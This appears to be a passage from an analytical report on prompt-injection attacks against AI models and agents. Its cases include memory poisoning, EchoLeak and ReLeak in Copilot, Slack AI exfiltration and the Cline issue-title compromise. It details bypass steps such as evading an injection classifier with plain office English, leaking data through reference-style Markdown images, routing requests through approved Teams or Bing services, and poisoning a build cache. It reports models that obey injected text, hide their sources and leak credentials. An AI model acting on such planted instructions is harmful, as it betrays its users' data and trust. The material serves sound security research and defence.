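The last column counts only attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, which makes Claude look as easy to poison as ChatGPT. In the laboratory, Claude saved just 13 of the 200 notes about actions, and the team tried six of the successful attacks on Claude's website. Multiplying the laboratory rate by the share that also worked on the website gives a rough estimate of how often an attacker who starts from scratch would succeed. For notes about actions, this is 97% for ChatGPT, about a third for Gemini and 6.5% for Claude. The true rates could be higher, because the team didn't try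 the attacks that failed in the laboratory, and the estimate assumes they would all fail on the website too. The samples are also tiny. If only 61% of Claude's successful attacks carried over to the website, six out of six would still work about one time in twenty.

Gemini's lower count may have little to do with resistance to attack. In several runs, Gemini replied that it couldn't form memories, although the testers had switched the feature on. In others, it reported saving a memory, but none appeared in the user's list. Pulipaka and colleagues think this inconsistency probably explains the lower count. They report the results for ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi in the main text but put Gemini's in an appendix, so anyone who reads only the main text will think the attacks carried over more reliably than they did.

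Even with Gemini included, 86 of the 100 attempts succeeded, compared with 22.4% when Nguyen and colleagues replayed attacks in coding products. One likely reason is that Pulipaka and colleagues had built their laboratory to resemble the products. Saving a note also takes only one tool call, and many of the coding attacks needed more. So laboratory results can carry over well to a product if the researchers copy its surroundings closely and the attack is short.

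Pulipaka and colleagues ended the website test when the note was saved and didn't check in later conversations whether the assistants on the four sites acted on it, so the overall rates of 41% and above remain laboratory figures. Those rates may also become outdated quickly, because a vendor could add a warning to the developer's instructions without telling anyone. In the laboratory, the team's best warning of this kind cut the share of notes about beliefs and conversation that GPT-5.4 saved from 99.4% to zero. The same warning was much less effective for Kimi, which still saved 64.6% of those notes when the team adapted the attack to the warning.

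### Johann Rehberger's demonstrations on ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had shown the whole sequence on a live product two years earlier, in May 2024. His post *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, on the blog Embrace The Red, described three ways for a stranger's text to reach ChatGPT's memory. A Google document that the user mentioned in a chat could make ChatGPT save several false memories at once, which it then recalled in a new conversation. An uploaded image could also make it save memories. Web pages worked less reliably. ChatGPT at first read the page without saving anything, and Rehberger got past this only a few times.

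Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI, which closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. At that point, Rehberger had shown that an attacker could add false information to the user's notes or delete all of them. In September 2024 Rehberger published a more serious version, *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. The planted note was an instruction to load an image, which could be invisible, from the attacker's server in every reply and to include the conversation in the image's address. The server could then record whatever the user typed in that chat and every later one.

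Attackers could already use image addresses to exfiltrate data, and in December 2023 OpenAI added a check on those addresses to ChatGPT's website. The check didn't cover the later Mac app, where Rehberger's attack worked. OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024 so that it no longer sent the data. This closed the route by which the false memory did the most damage, but Rehberger stressed that a website or document could still write memories.

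Other security companies later found different ways to change the same memory. OpenAI had given web browsing to a second model with no access to the user's notes, presumably to limit what injections could do. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT* describes how a page could make that second model repeat instructions to the main one, which then changed the memory. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a shared file plants a note in memory that makes ChatGPT leak data before it answers each question. These proofs of concept show the full attack working on a real product, something Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test.

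### Companies that plant recommendations

Marketers went on to use the technique at scale. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that its security researchers had reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts that tried to plant promotional notes. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including one that sold security products, in more than a dozen industries such as health, finance and legal services.

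Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. An honest prompt contains only a request to summarise the page. The prompts that Microsoft collected also included instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source, or as the first place to look on some subject. The most aggressive included a paragraph of advertising copy for the assistant to store. Visitors can see the full prompt by hovering over the button, but few are likely to check. Companies need little skill to do this because free software generates the buttons. The software's promoters market the buttons as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

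In the laboratory, Pulipaka and colleagues hid the attacker's text in a document, so an assistant that kept documents and instructions strictly apart would have ignored it. The button puts the text into the user's own message, so even a model with a perfect separation score would obey it as the user's request. Marking uploaded documents as untrusted, one of the defences the team tried, wouldn't help either. Having the application ask the user before it saves a memory that arrived through a link is more promising.

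Microsoft's report is good evidence that companies attempted these attacks, but poor evidence that the attacks did harm. Its researchers don't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether anyone received a different recommendation afterwards. They say only that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases they could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Microsoft's Copilot. The report's most alarming passages, such as a business that puts its reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells the email security product whose data it used. However, the main count covers links sent by email, so it would miss companies that put the buttons only on their websites.

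Microsoft counted about 50 prompts and 31 companies, but a later summary puts the number of companies at over 50. That summary is AI-generated and appears in the entry *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) in the public AI incident monitor kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

### What the attackers wanted

Liu and colleagues tried to steal developers' instructions and use their models for free. Rehberger targeted private conversations. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a wide range of goals, including exfiltration, sabotage of the user's work, invented facts about the user and commercial manipulation. The companies in Microsoft's report wanted only commercial manipulation, which was among the easiest goals to plant in the laboratory, while exfiltration was among the harder ones.

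A real attacker has good reasons to prefer promotion. A note that a certain website is a good source on cryptocurrency looks like an ordinary preference, so the model is unlikely to reject it and a user reading through the list is unlikely to question it. Promotion also needs no server to receive stolen data and no second flaw like the one in the Mac app. In the laboratory, planted notes had most of their effect when the user asked about a related subject, which suggests that a promotional note would have most of its effect when a customer is choosing what to buy.

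Some of the people involved may not regard it as an attack. After Microsoft's report, Search Engine Land, a trade publication for search marketers, discussed whether the buttons were a useful feature or a form of manipulation, and answered, "It depends." A button that only asks for a summary is harmless, but one that also changes what the assistant later recommends, without telling the visitor, fits the definition of prompt injection even if an ordinary business is behind it.

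The later paper *Remembered as Brief* (2026) considers an attack that would be even harder to notice, in which a planted note says that the user likes short answers. The note contains nothing false or promotional, but it can lead the assistant to leave out a warning about a medicine or an investment. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model judge whether an assistant's behaviour reflected the planted note, and a short answer would count as reflecting it whether or not it omitted something important. Microsoft's suggested search for words such as "remember" and "trusted" in links could find the prompt that planted the note if it came through a link, but not the missing warning.

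## The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Most of the memory attacks required the user to upload a document, open a page or click a button. An assistant that searches its user's mailbox is easier to attack, because anyone can send the user an email. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, warned of this when companies had only begun to announce such assistants. They listed data theft among the possible results of indirect injection and described one scenario in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up private data and emails it out.

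The researchers had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, so they tested the attack on a chat application they had built on OpenAI's models, with imitation tools for searching the web, handling email and keeping notes. Every tool returned text the researchers had prepared. A planted email made the model forward that same email to the user's contacts, whose own assistants might then do the same.

The team also attacked two real products. They hid instructions in web pages on their own computer and opened the pages beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read them. In the data theft test, the chatbot persuaded a researcher posing as a journalist to give a name, then offered a link whose address contained the name in scrambled form. In GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, planted comments could influence the suggestions but were much less effective in larger programs.

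The theft that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on a real product depended on a person volunteering the information and clicking a link. Automatic theft from a company's mailbox was still hypothetical. They did not measure success rates, though they reported that their attacks often worked as first written.

### Sending data out through links and images

An attacker who controls what an assistant writes still needs a way to receive the data. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory put the data in the address of an image, which software requests as soon as it displays the answer. A link's address can carry data in the same way, but the attacker receives it only if the user clicks the link.

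Willison (2023) described an early example that April, in which Roman Samoilenko used a one-pixel image to carry data out of ChatGPT. Rehberger found the same weakness in Microsoft's Bing Chat. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, the malicious text could be a user comment or an advertisement on a web page. Rehberger recounted in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* that Microsoft fixed Bing Chat and Anthropic fixed Claude, while OpenAI at first declined to fix ChatGPT. Microsoft therefore knew about this way of extracting data well before anyone reported EchoLeak.

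### From an email to the attacker's server

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's own material. It searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, then adds the most relevant passages to the language model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The mailbox includes email from outside the organisation, so text written by someone without access to Copilot can end up in the model's input.

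Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found a way to exploit this in January 2025. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025) gives the researchers' own account in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the attack from public information and match each step to the security control that should have stopped it.

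The attack starts with an email to an employee, who doesn't have to open it. The email can come from any address. Mail filters look for spam and malicious attachments, but this message resembles ordinary business text.

The email then has to turn up when the employee asks Copilot a question. Search software of this kind often converts passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages closest in meaning to the question. A short email would turn up only for questions on its own subject. Aim Labs wrote a long email with many sections. Each section was presented as a guide to a different office matter, such as taking leave, and contained the same hidden request. Because such software usually splits long documents into pieces, one email could match many unrelated questions. Ravia reports that this worked for various topics but doesn't say how often.

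EchoLeak is usually described as "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click anything, but the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that causes it to retrieve the attacker's email.

Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained on examples, to catch injected text before it reached the model. It was called the XPIA classifier, after cross-prompt injection, Microsoft's name for the attack. In March 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) announced a public preview of a tool that customers could use for the same purpose. Aim Labs got past Copilot's classifier with plain office English, by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning Copilot or AI. Greshake and colleagues had wondered whether attackers could evade filters with stronger encoding or obfuscation, but this attack needed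 neither.

Once the model had the text, it followed the instruction to pick the most sensitive information in its input and add it to a web address. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which uses punctuation to mark links and images. Microsoft's software removed links to outside sites only if the address came directly after the link's text. Markdown also allows the address to appear elsewhere, like a footnote, and the software missed links and images written that way.

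The browser still blocked the image because the attacker's server wasn't on the content security policy of Copilot's web page, a list of the sites from which the browser may load material. The list did include many Microsoft services. The researchers first found a SharePoint feature that would fetch an outside address on request, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found a Teams feature that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams requested the attacker's address, which contained the private data. This technique is called server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request on the attacker's behalf.

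The email also contained an instruction never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers but said little in its advisory about how, so most of the remedies below are proposals by Reddy and Gujral. The last column uses Microsoft's (2025) distinction between deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic defences, which only make it less likely to succeed.

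| Step | Control that failed | Remedy | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Mail filtering | Remove outside links and images before the model reads the email | Deterministic |
| Copilot retrieves it | Limits on access | Use only internal sources unless the user asks for outside mail | Deterministic |
| The text passes the classifier | Checking of inputs | Train on injections that read like business mail | Probabilistic |
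| Private data enters an address | Checking of outputs | Allow only approved notation and approved addresses | Deterministic |
| The browser fetches the address | Content security policy | Approve no service that will fetch any address it receives | Deterministic |

Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft began removing some links and images from outside content and reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Such a restriction makes Copilot less useful, because an employee who asks when a delivery will arrive may well need the supplier's email.

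Reddy and Gujral also rate eight defences against six parts of the attack, but these ratings are only informed guesses. They mention "our tests" in one passage, but state in the limitations section that they ran no experiments and didn't reproduce the attack. They rate a strict content security policy as effective against requests routed through Teams. Copilot already had such a policy, and it failed because Teams was on the approved list. A stricter policy would help only if it excluded every service that could make the same kind of request.

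### The model's mistake and the software's

The model's one basic mistake was to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Its other misbehaviour, such as choosing a secret, writing it into a URL and omitting the source, came from following those instructions. A model confuses data with instructions in the same way when injected text makes it end a summary with "pineapple".

The surrounding software made that mistake dangerous by putting an outsider's email into the same input as confidential files, letting the address through and loading the image automatically. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot couldn't send email on its own, unlike the assistant in Greshake and colleagues' scenario. The model only wrote text, and the browser and Teams turned that text into a message to the attacker. Greshake and colleagues had already pointed out that an operation meant only to read something, such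 as fetching a web address, can also send information.

Ravia emphasizes the model's role. Aim Labs coined the term "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is a version of the confused deputy problem, in which the attacker's email makes Copilot use the employee's access. In an interview for *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, similarly said that agents have a basic design flaw because they handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process".

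In a post published a month after the disclosure, Microsoft emphasizes the software more. Its staff call indirect injection an inherent risk of language models and describe designing products so that a successful injection does no harm. As an example, they write that after Rehberger's report of image exfiltration, Microsoft blocked the technique deterministically and looked for variants.

EchoLeak complicates the case for that approach, because it used a variant of the same technique. The link filter was deterministic in that it treated the same notation the same way every time, but its programmers hadn't covered all the notation that Copilot's page could display. The content security policy also worked as its list specified. Fixed rules still seem better than the model's judgement for stopping the theft, because engineers can list and test the notations and services involved but can't list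 every way of phrasing a request. However, the rules are only guaranteed to work in the cases their designers thought of.

The public vulnerability catalogue has no obvious category for the model's role in EchoLeak. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, classifies EchoLeak as command injection, a type of flaw familiar from ordinary software. Microsoft's record, as updated in February 2026 and reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, uses a broader class for output that a program passes on without making it safe for the next component. That class describes the flaw in the link filter well, but it doesn't cover the model following the email's instructions.

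### Whether EchoLeak was a real-world exploit

The only people known to have carried out the EchoLeak attack are the researchers who found it, and Reddy and Gujral conclude that private disclosure "prevented harm". Their subtitle still calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, and they write that someone had "weaponized" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Copilot was a real product, and by their count more than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024.

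Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), marked the flaw as not exploited. Microsoft also rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. The score estimates how bad an attack could be, not how much damage was done. According to the scoring details in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), it was so high because an attacker needed no account and no action by the user, and could reach highly confidential data.

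A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed the company to fix the problem before it affected customers. Ravia knew of no affected customers and wrote that Microsoft had confirmed there were none. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk, but that there was no evidence of anyone targeting a customer.

These statements agree, but they aren't independent. Microsoft ran the servers and was in the best position to look for attacks, but it didn't explain in its advisory how it checked. It may have had good evidence, because any stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. A customer would have had much more trouble detecting an attack, because Copilot didn't cite the email.

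Someone else could also have found the flaw in the months before Microsoft fixed it. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025, and Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered further problems in May. Microsoft completed the fix that month and published its advisory on 11 June. Gruss considered the delay very long by industry standards and attributed it partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of problem to them.

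On the public evidence, EchoLeak is a proof of concept, not a production incident. It is an unusually strong one because it worked on the actual product and got past several defences in sequence. However, Ravia doesn't report how many versions of the email failed or how often the final one worked.

Whether EchoLeak was the "first" also depends on how one defines the category. Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia argues more narrowly that in earlier attacks, the user had to direct the chatbot to malicious material, or the attacker could extract only very limited data. That difference is real, but Aim Security sold protection against "scope violations" and so had a commercial reason to present them as a new class of threat.

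### Slack AI and the question of who may read what

Ten months before EchoLeak became public, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrated a similar theft from Slack AI, which answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages. In the demonstration, an employee stores an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. An attacker with an account in the same workspace posts instructions in a public channel with no other members. When the employee asks Slack AI for the key, it retrieves both messages. It then shows a false error message with a link to log in again, and the link's address contains the key.

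The Slack AI attack is harder to carry out than EchoLeak because it requires an account in the workspace and a click from the victim. Both attacks exploit the same weakness in how the assistants use sources. Slack AI combined text that the attacker could write with text that only the victim could read, and in this example it cited only the victim's private channel. The attack worked even though the attacker never had access to that channel.

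PromptArmor, a company that assesses the risks of AI products, reported the flaw on 14 August 2024. Slack's security team asked for more information, then replied on 19 August that the evidence was insufficient. It said that any workspace member can search messages in public channels and that this was "intended behavior".

Slack's reply correctly described who may read a public message but missed PromptArmor's concern, which was what such a message could make the assistant do with private messages. Conventional access controls don't cover this, because every read in the attack was permitted.

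PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack worked only "under very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. The speed of the patch suggests that publication changed the company's assessment, though Slack described the patch only as the result of an investigation. PromptArmor also warned that Slack AI had just begun reading uploaded files, which might let someone without an account plant instructions in a PDF, though it hadn't tested this.

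Some of the research literature now calls the Slack demonstration an "incident". *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) includes it in a list of incidents and describes it as leaking data from "the victim's private channels", although the victim was a test account. The same list contains a real espionage campaign, so a count of its entries would combine demonstrations with actual attacks.

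### Two more routes out of Copilot in 2026

Microsoft's repairs to Copilot didn't end this kind of theft. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a flaw that needed one click on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Much like the "Summarize with AI" buttons, the link carried a prompt, which made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and write what it found into an image address. Microsoft's software for making such images harmless ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so it had already requested the image by then.

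The content security policy also failed again, this time because it approved Bing. Bing's image search fetches pictures from any address it receives, so it could pass data to the attacker just as Teams had. The list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing, so checking that list for services that fetch outside addresses might have revealed this route a year earlier. Varonis recommends such a check, along with making each part of an answer safe before the browser displays it.

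On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. All three started with an unread email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file or code. The sandbox, an isolated area for running programs, was documented as blocking outgoing traffic, but the block failed. Microsoft closed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November.

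The researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made", as quoted in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). They work for a security company and have an interest in saying so, but three new routes in a product that had already had this problem are good evidence for their view. They knew of no affected customers, so ReLeak too is a proof of concept. Two days later, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the work under a headline about a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims".

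## How an issue report led to a malicious release of the Cline coding assistant

EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack have no known victims. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, and developers downloaded it about 4,000 times. The publisher used a stolen password, which the thief probably got by writing an instruction to an AI agent in the title of a bug report.

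### An agent that sorted bug reports

Cline's developers keep their code in a public repository on GitHub, a website for storing and discussing software. Anyone with a free account can open an issue there, which is a public bug report or feature request. On 21 December 2025 the developers began using an AI agent to sort new issues. They ran it through GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, called workflows, on a temporary computer when something happens in the repository. When someone opened an issue, the workflow started Anthropic's model Claude with a prompt that included the issue's title and an instruction to respond.

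The developers ran Claude through an Anthropic component called Claude Code Action, which they set so that anyone could trigger it. They also let Claude run commands on the temporary computer. Cline later called this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access" in its *Post-mortem*, meaning that any user could run any command.

A second workflow in the same repository built and published a test version of Cline every night. It held three tokens, which are passwords for programs, that let it publish to the public registries from which developers install software: the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm. The same tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary customers use.

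### From the title to the publishing token

Security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the vulnerability in late December and described it in February in *Clinejection*. An attacker opens an issue whose title imitates a tool error message and includes a request to install a helper package. Claude installs the package, which can include a script that runs during installation, so the attacker's code runs without Claude having read it. Khan tested this on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many there were.

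The attacker now controls a temporary computer with little on it worth stealing. Cline's developers had given the sorting workflow permission only to read the code and edit issues, and the one valuable secret it could access directly was a key for Anthropic's service. But GitHub keeps a cache of downloaded components, which a repository's workflows share to save time. Any workflow can write to this cache, even one that doesn't need it. An attacker can fill the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine components, then replace them with altered ones. The nightly workflow loads the altered components and runs the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. A change GitHub made in November 2025 had cut the time this takes from up to a day to minutes.

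Only the first step needs a language model. The remaining steps are a known attack on build systems, and Khan had already released a free tool that automates them.

### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January (in a message to Cline's chief executive) and 7 February, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. The company later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

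Cline also began replacing its tokens that day, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

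At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline compared it with the previous release and found one change besides the version number, an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The company published a clean version about eight hours later. It says the release contained no malicious code and had little effect on users. The release was malicious more in how it was published than in what it contained, but the same script could have installed any software.

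The figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from the security company StepSecurity. It isn't a count of affected people, because automated systems also download packages and one developer may download the same package several times. The headline of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* wrongly equates downloads with compromised machines. Some independent evidence suggests that the release reached real computers. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's editor extension, which had passed five million installations, was not compromised because the company had replaced its tokens correctly on 9 February.

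### Which links are confirmed

| Link in the chain | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could steer the agent | Cline's account and Khan's tests | Confirmed |
| Someone tried it on the real repository | An issue opened on 28 January | Documented |
| Someone altered the cache | Failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February | Likely |
| The thief took the npm token this way | The order of events and the anonymous email | Inferred |
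| Someone published version 2.3.0 with the exposed token | Cline's account | Confirmed |
| The person who opened the issue also published the release | None | Unknown |

The January issue is the best evidence that someone used prompt injection. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the events from public GitHub records. An account called "glthub-actions", a misspelling of GitHub's name, copied the repository at 3:39 am on 28 January. Twelve minutes later it opened an issue containing an injection, and within about five minutes it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". The failed nightly runs then showed a distinctive trace of Khan's tool. Khan calls the sorting agent "the most obvious path" into the cache but says it's unclear whether the intruder used it.

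Cline explains how an attacker could have stolen the token and says that a third party later used it, but doesn't say that it was stolen this way. mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), from the same investigation as Bargury's timeline, leaves open whether "glthub-actions" published the release or someone else had obtained the tokens. The AI Incident Database's *Cline CLI* entry says that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited prompt injection. The unauthorised release makes this a production incident regardless of who published it or how they got the token. Prompt injection is the probable cause, and none of these accounts proposes another.

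### The stages that benchmarks leave out

Security analysts call the sequence of stages in an attack a kill chain. *The Promptware Kill Chain*, by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, proposes one with seven stages for attacks that begin with a prompt. It uses "promptware" for prompts that work like malicious software. The paper appeared in January 2026, so it doesn't cover Cline. The table applies the seven stages to the Cline attack as reconstructed above and shows which of them the InjecAgent benchmark tests.

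| Stage | Meaning | Cline | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | Title of an issue | Assumed |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes the model's refusals or instructions | Apparently unnecessary | Tested with one added sentence |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model explore its surroundings | Unnecessary, since the workflow was public | Left out |
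| Persistence | The attack outlasts the session | Altered components in the cache | Left out |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions | None reported | Left out |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other systems | From the sorting workflow to the nightly one | Left out |
| Action on objective | The attacker does the intended harm | Token theft, then the release | One tool call, or two for data theft |

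Even AgentDojo's longer tests stop when the agent finishes its task. At Cline, the harm came later and outside the agent's workflow. The nightly workflow ran hours after the agent had finished, and the malicious release appeared 20 days after the January issue. A benchmark could still have caught the model's decisive mistake, which was to run a stranger's program. That was the attack goal that had worried CAISI most. But a tester who looked only at the sorting workflow's permissions would probably have expected Cline to lose only one Anthropic key.

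The stages are less useful as a measure of severity. Brodt and colleagues applied them to 36 studies and incidents. The share with four or more stages rose from none of three in 2023 to seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 from January 2025 through January 2026. Most of the cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the trend partly reflects what researchers chose to attempt. Brodt and colleagues also count an email that stays in a mailbox as persistence, which helps EchoLeak reach four stages. They treat any later stages that an attacker carries out with ordinary code as outside the promptware chain. Under that rule, the Cline attack might have only two stages, fewer than EchoLeak, although the Cline attack had real victims.

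### Warnings before the theft and measurements after it

The company Aikido Security published its "PromptPwnd" research on 4 December 2025, 17 days before Cline's developers added their agent. According to Khan, the research describes the exact mistake the developers made. Academics had warned about indirect injection in general since 2023, but their first large measurements of build pipelines, the automated workflows that test and publish software, came only after the incident.

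Wang, Hou and colleagues cited the Cline attack as part of the motivation for *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (May 2026). They wrote a program that traces an outsider's text through a workflow and ran it on 13,392 public workflows that use AI. It flagged 519, and manual review confirmed that 496 (3.7% of those tested) were exploitable, including 343 that nobody had reported. One was in OpenAI's repository for its coding agent Codex, and another was an official Google example.

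Of the 496, 103 have the same kind of flaw as Cline, in which a stranger's text reaches an agent that can take actions. In 419, the model's answer feeds a later script, such as one that labels issues. Some have both flaws. Manual review can show that a stranger's text reaches the model, but not how often a model would follow instructions in it. Wang and colleagues' categories of harm also don't include reaching a second workflow through a shared cache.

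They had as much trouble reporting flaws as Khan did. Of the 187 unreported cases they prioritized, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. They had received only 26 responses by the time they wrote the paper.

### GitInject's attacks on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked working pipelines. For each test, their software creates a temporary GitHub repository, installs a real workflow, submits the attack as an outsider would, checks the outcome and deletes the repository. They tried 11 attacks, five times each, on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Each vendor's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

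The result depended heavily on where the attacker put the text. An outsider can propose a change to a project's code through a pull request, which an agent may review. Six of the nine models resisted every attack that put instructions in a pull request's description or in an issue, but seven of the nine obeyed both attacks that put them in a configuration file inside the proposed change. Developers normally use these files to give an agent standing guidance on their project, and the agent's software loaded the outsider's version as if the project's owners had written it.

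In one test, the pull request contained a security flaw and a configuration file with an instruction not to comment on that type of code. Claude missed the flaw when the file was present but found it without the file. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the configuration files. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test, followed both files.

None of the three Claude models obeyed text in a description or an issue, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had obeyed Khan's title every time. The models differed, but the difference in requests may matter more. Isbarov and colleagues asked Claude to reveal credentials or private information, or to approve flawed code, while Khan asked it to install a tool, which looks like part of the job. Five failed attempts are also weak evidence of safety. Isbarov and colleagues calculate that they are compatible with a success rate of up to 43.4% per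 attempt.

GitInject didn't reproduce the February attack. None of its 11 attacks uses the cache. It tested Cline in a different workflow, where Cline's own agent answers comments. In that workflow, an outsider could make the agent list the owner's private repositories.

Isbarov and colleagues also checked whether simulated tests would have predicted their results. They ran 69 combinations of attack, model and task in three simulators. Of these, 14 had succeeded in live workflows.

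| Simulator | Real successes predicted (of 14) | False alarms (of 55) | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 79.7% |

The two simulators with the higher agreement detected nothing, and they scored well because most of the attacks failed in reality. The simulators missed attacks mainly because their simulated command line returned nothing where a real GitHub computer holds a stored credential. The test was deliberately hard, since six of the ten underlying tasks relied on details of GitHub's computers that the simulators lack. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators weren't built for this purpose and that adding those details would narrow the gap.

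Live testing also showed that one of the attacks the team had used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest was a false alarm. The attack hid instructions in the error message of a failing test so that an agent would attach a release label to unreviewed code. It worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started from an outsider's account because GitHub leaves out a piece of information the workflow needs.

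The simplest defence was a one-line setting that stops GitHub's software from leaving a credential on the temporary computer. It cut successful pull-request attacks from nine to six, and the agent still completed all five ordinary reviews. Also restricting the agent's tools and removing documentation files from the proposed change cut successful attacks to two, but the agent then completed only four of the reviews. Refusing to review strangers' work was the only defence that stopped all nine attacks.

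### "Comment and Control" and attempts by strangers

On 15 April 2026, two months after the Cline release, security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed attacks on three vendors' coding agents under the name "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. They attacked Anthropic's security reviewer through a pull request title, Google's Gemini agent through issue comments, and GitHub's Copilot agent through a hidden comment in an issue. Each agent revealed credentials on GitHub, so the attacker needed no server to collect them. The attacks on the Anthropic and Google agents could start without any action by the victim, but someone had to assign the issue to Copilot for the third to work.

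GitHub had added three protections around Copilot's model: it removed secrets from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's work for credentials, and used a firewall to block most network connections. Guan's own account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), explains how each one failed. Other programs on the same computer still held the secrets, a simple encoding hid them from the scanner, and the data left through GitHub, which the firewall had to allow. EchoLeak had sent data out through Teams for the same reason.

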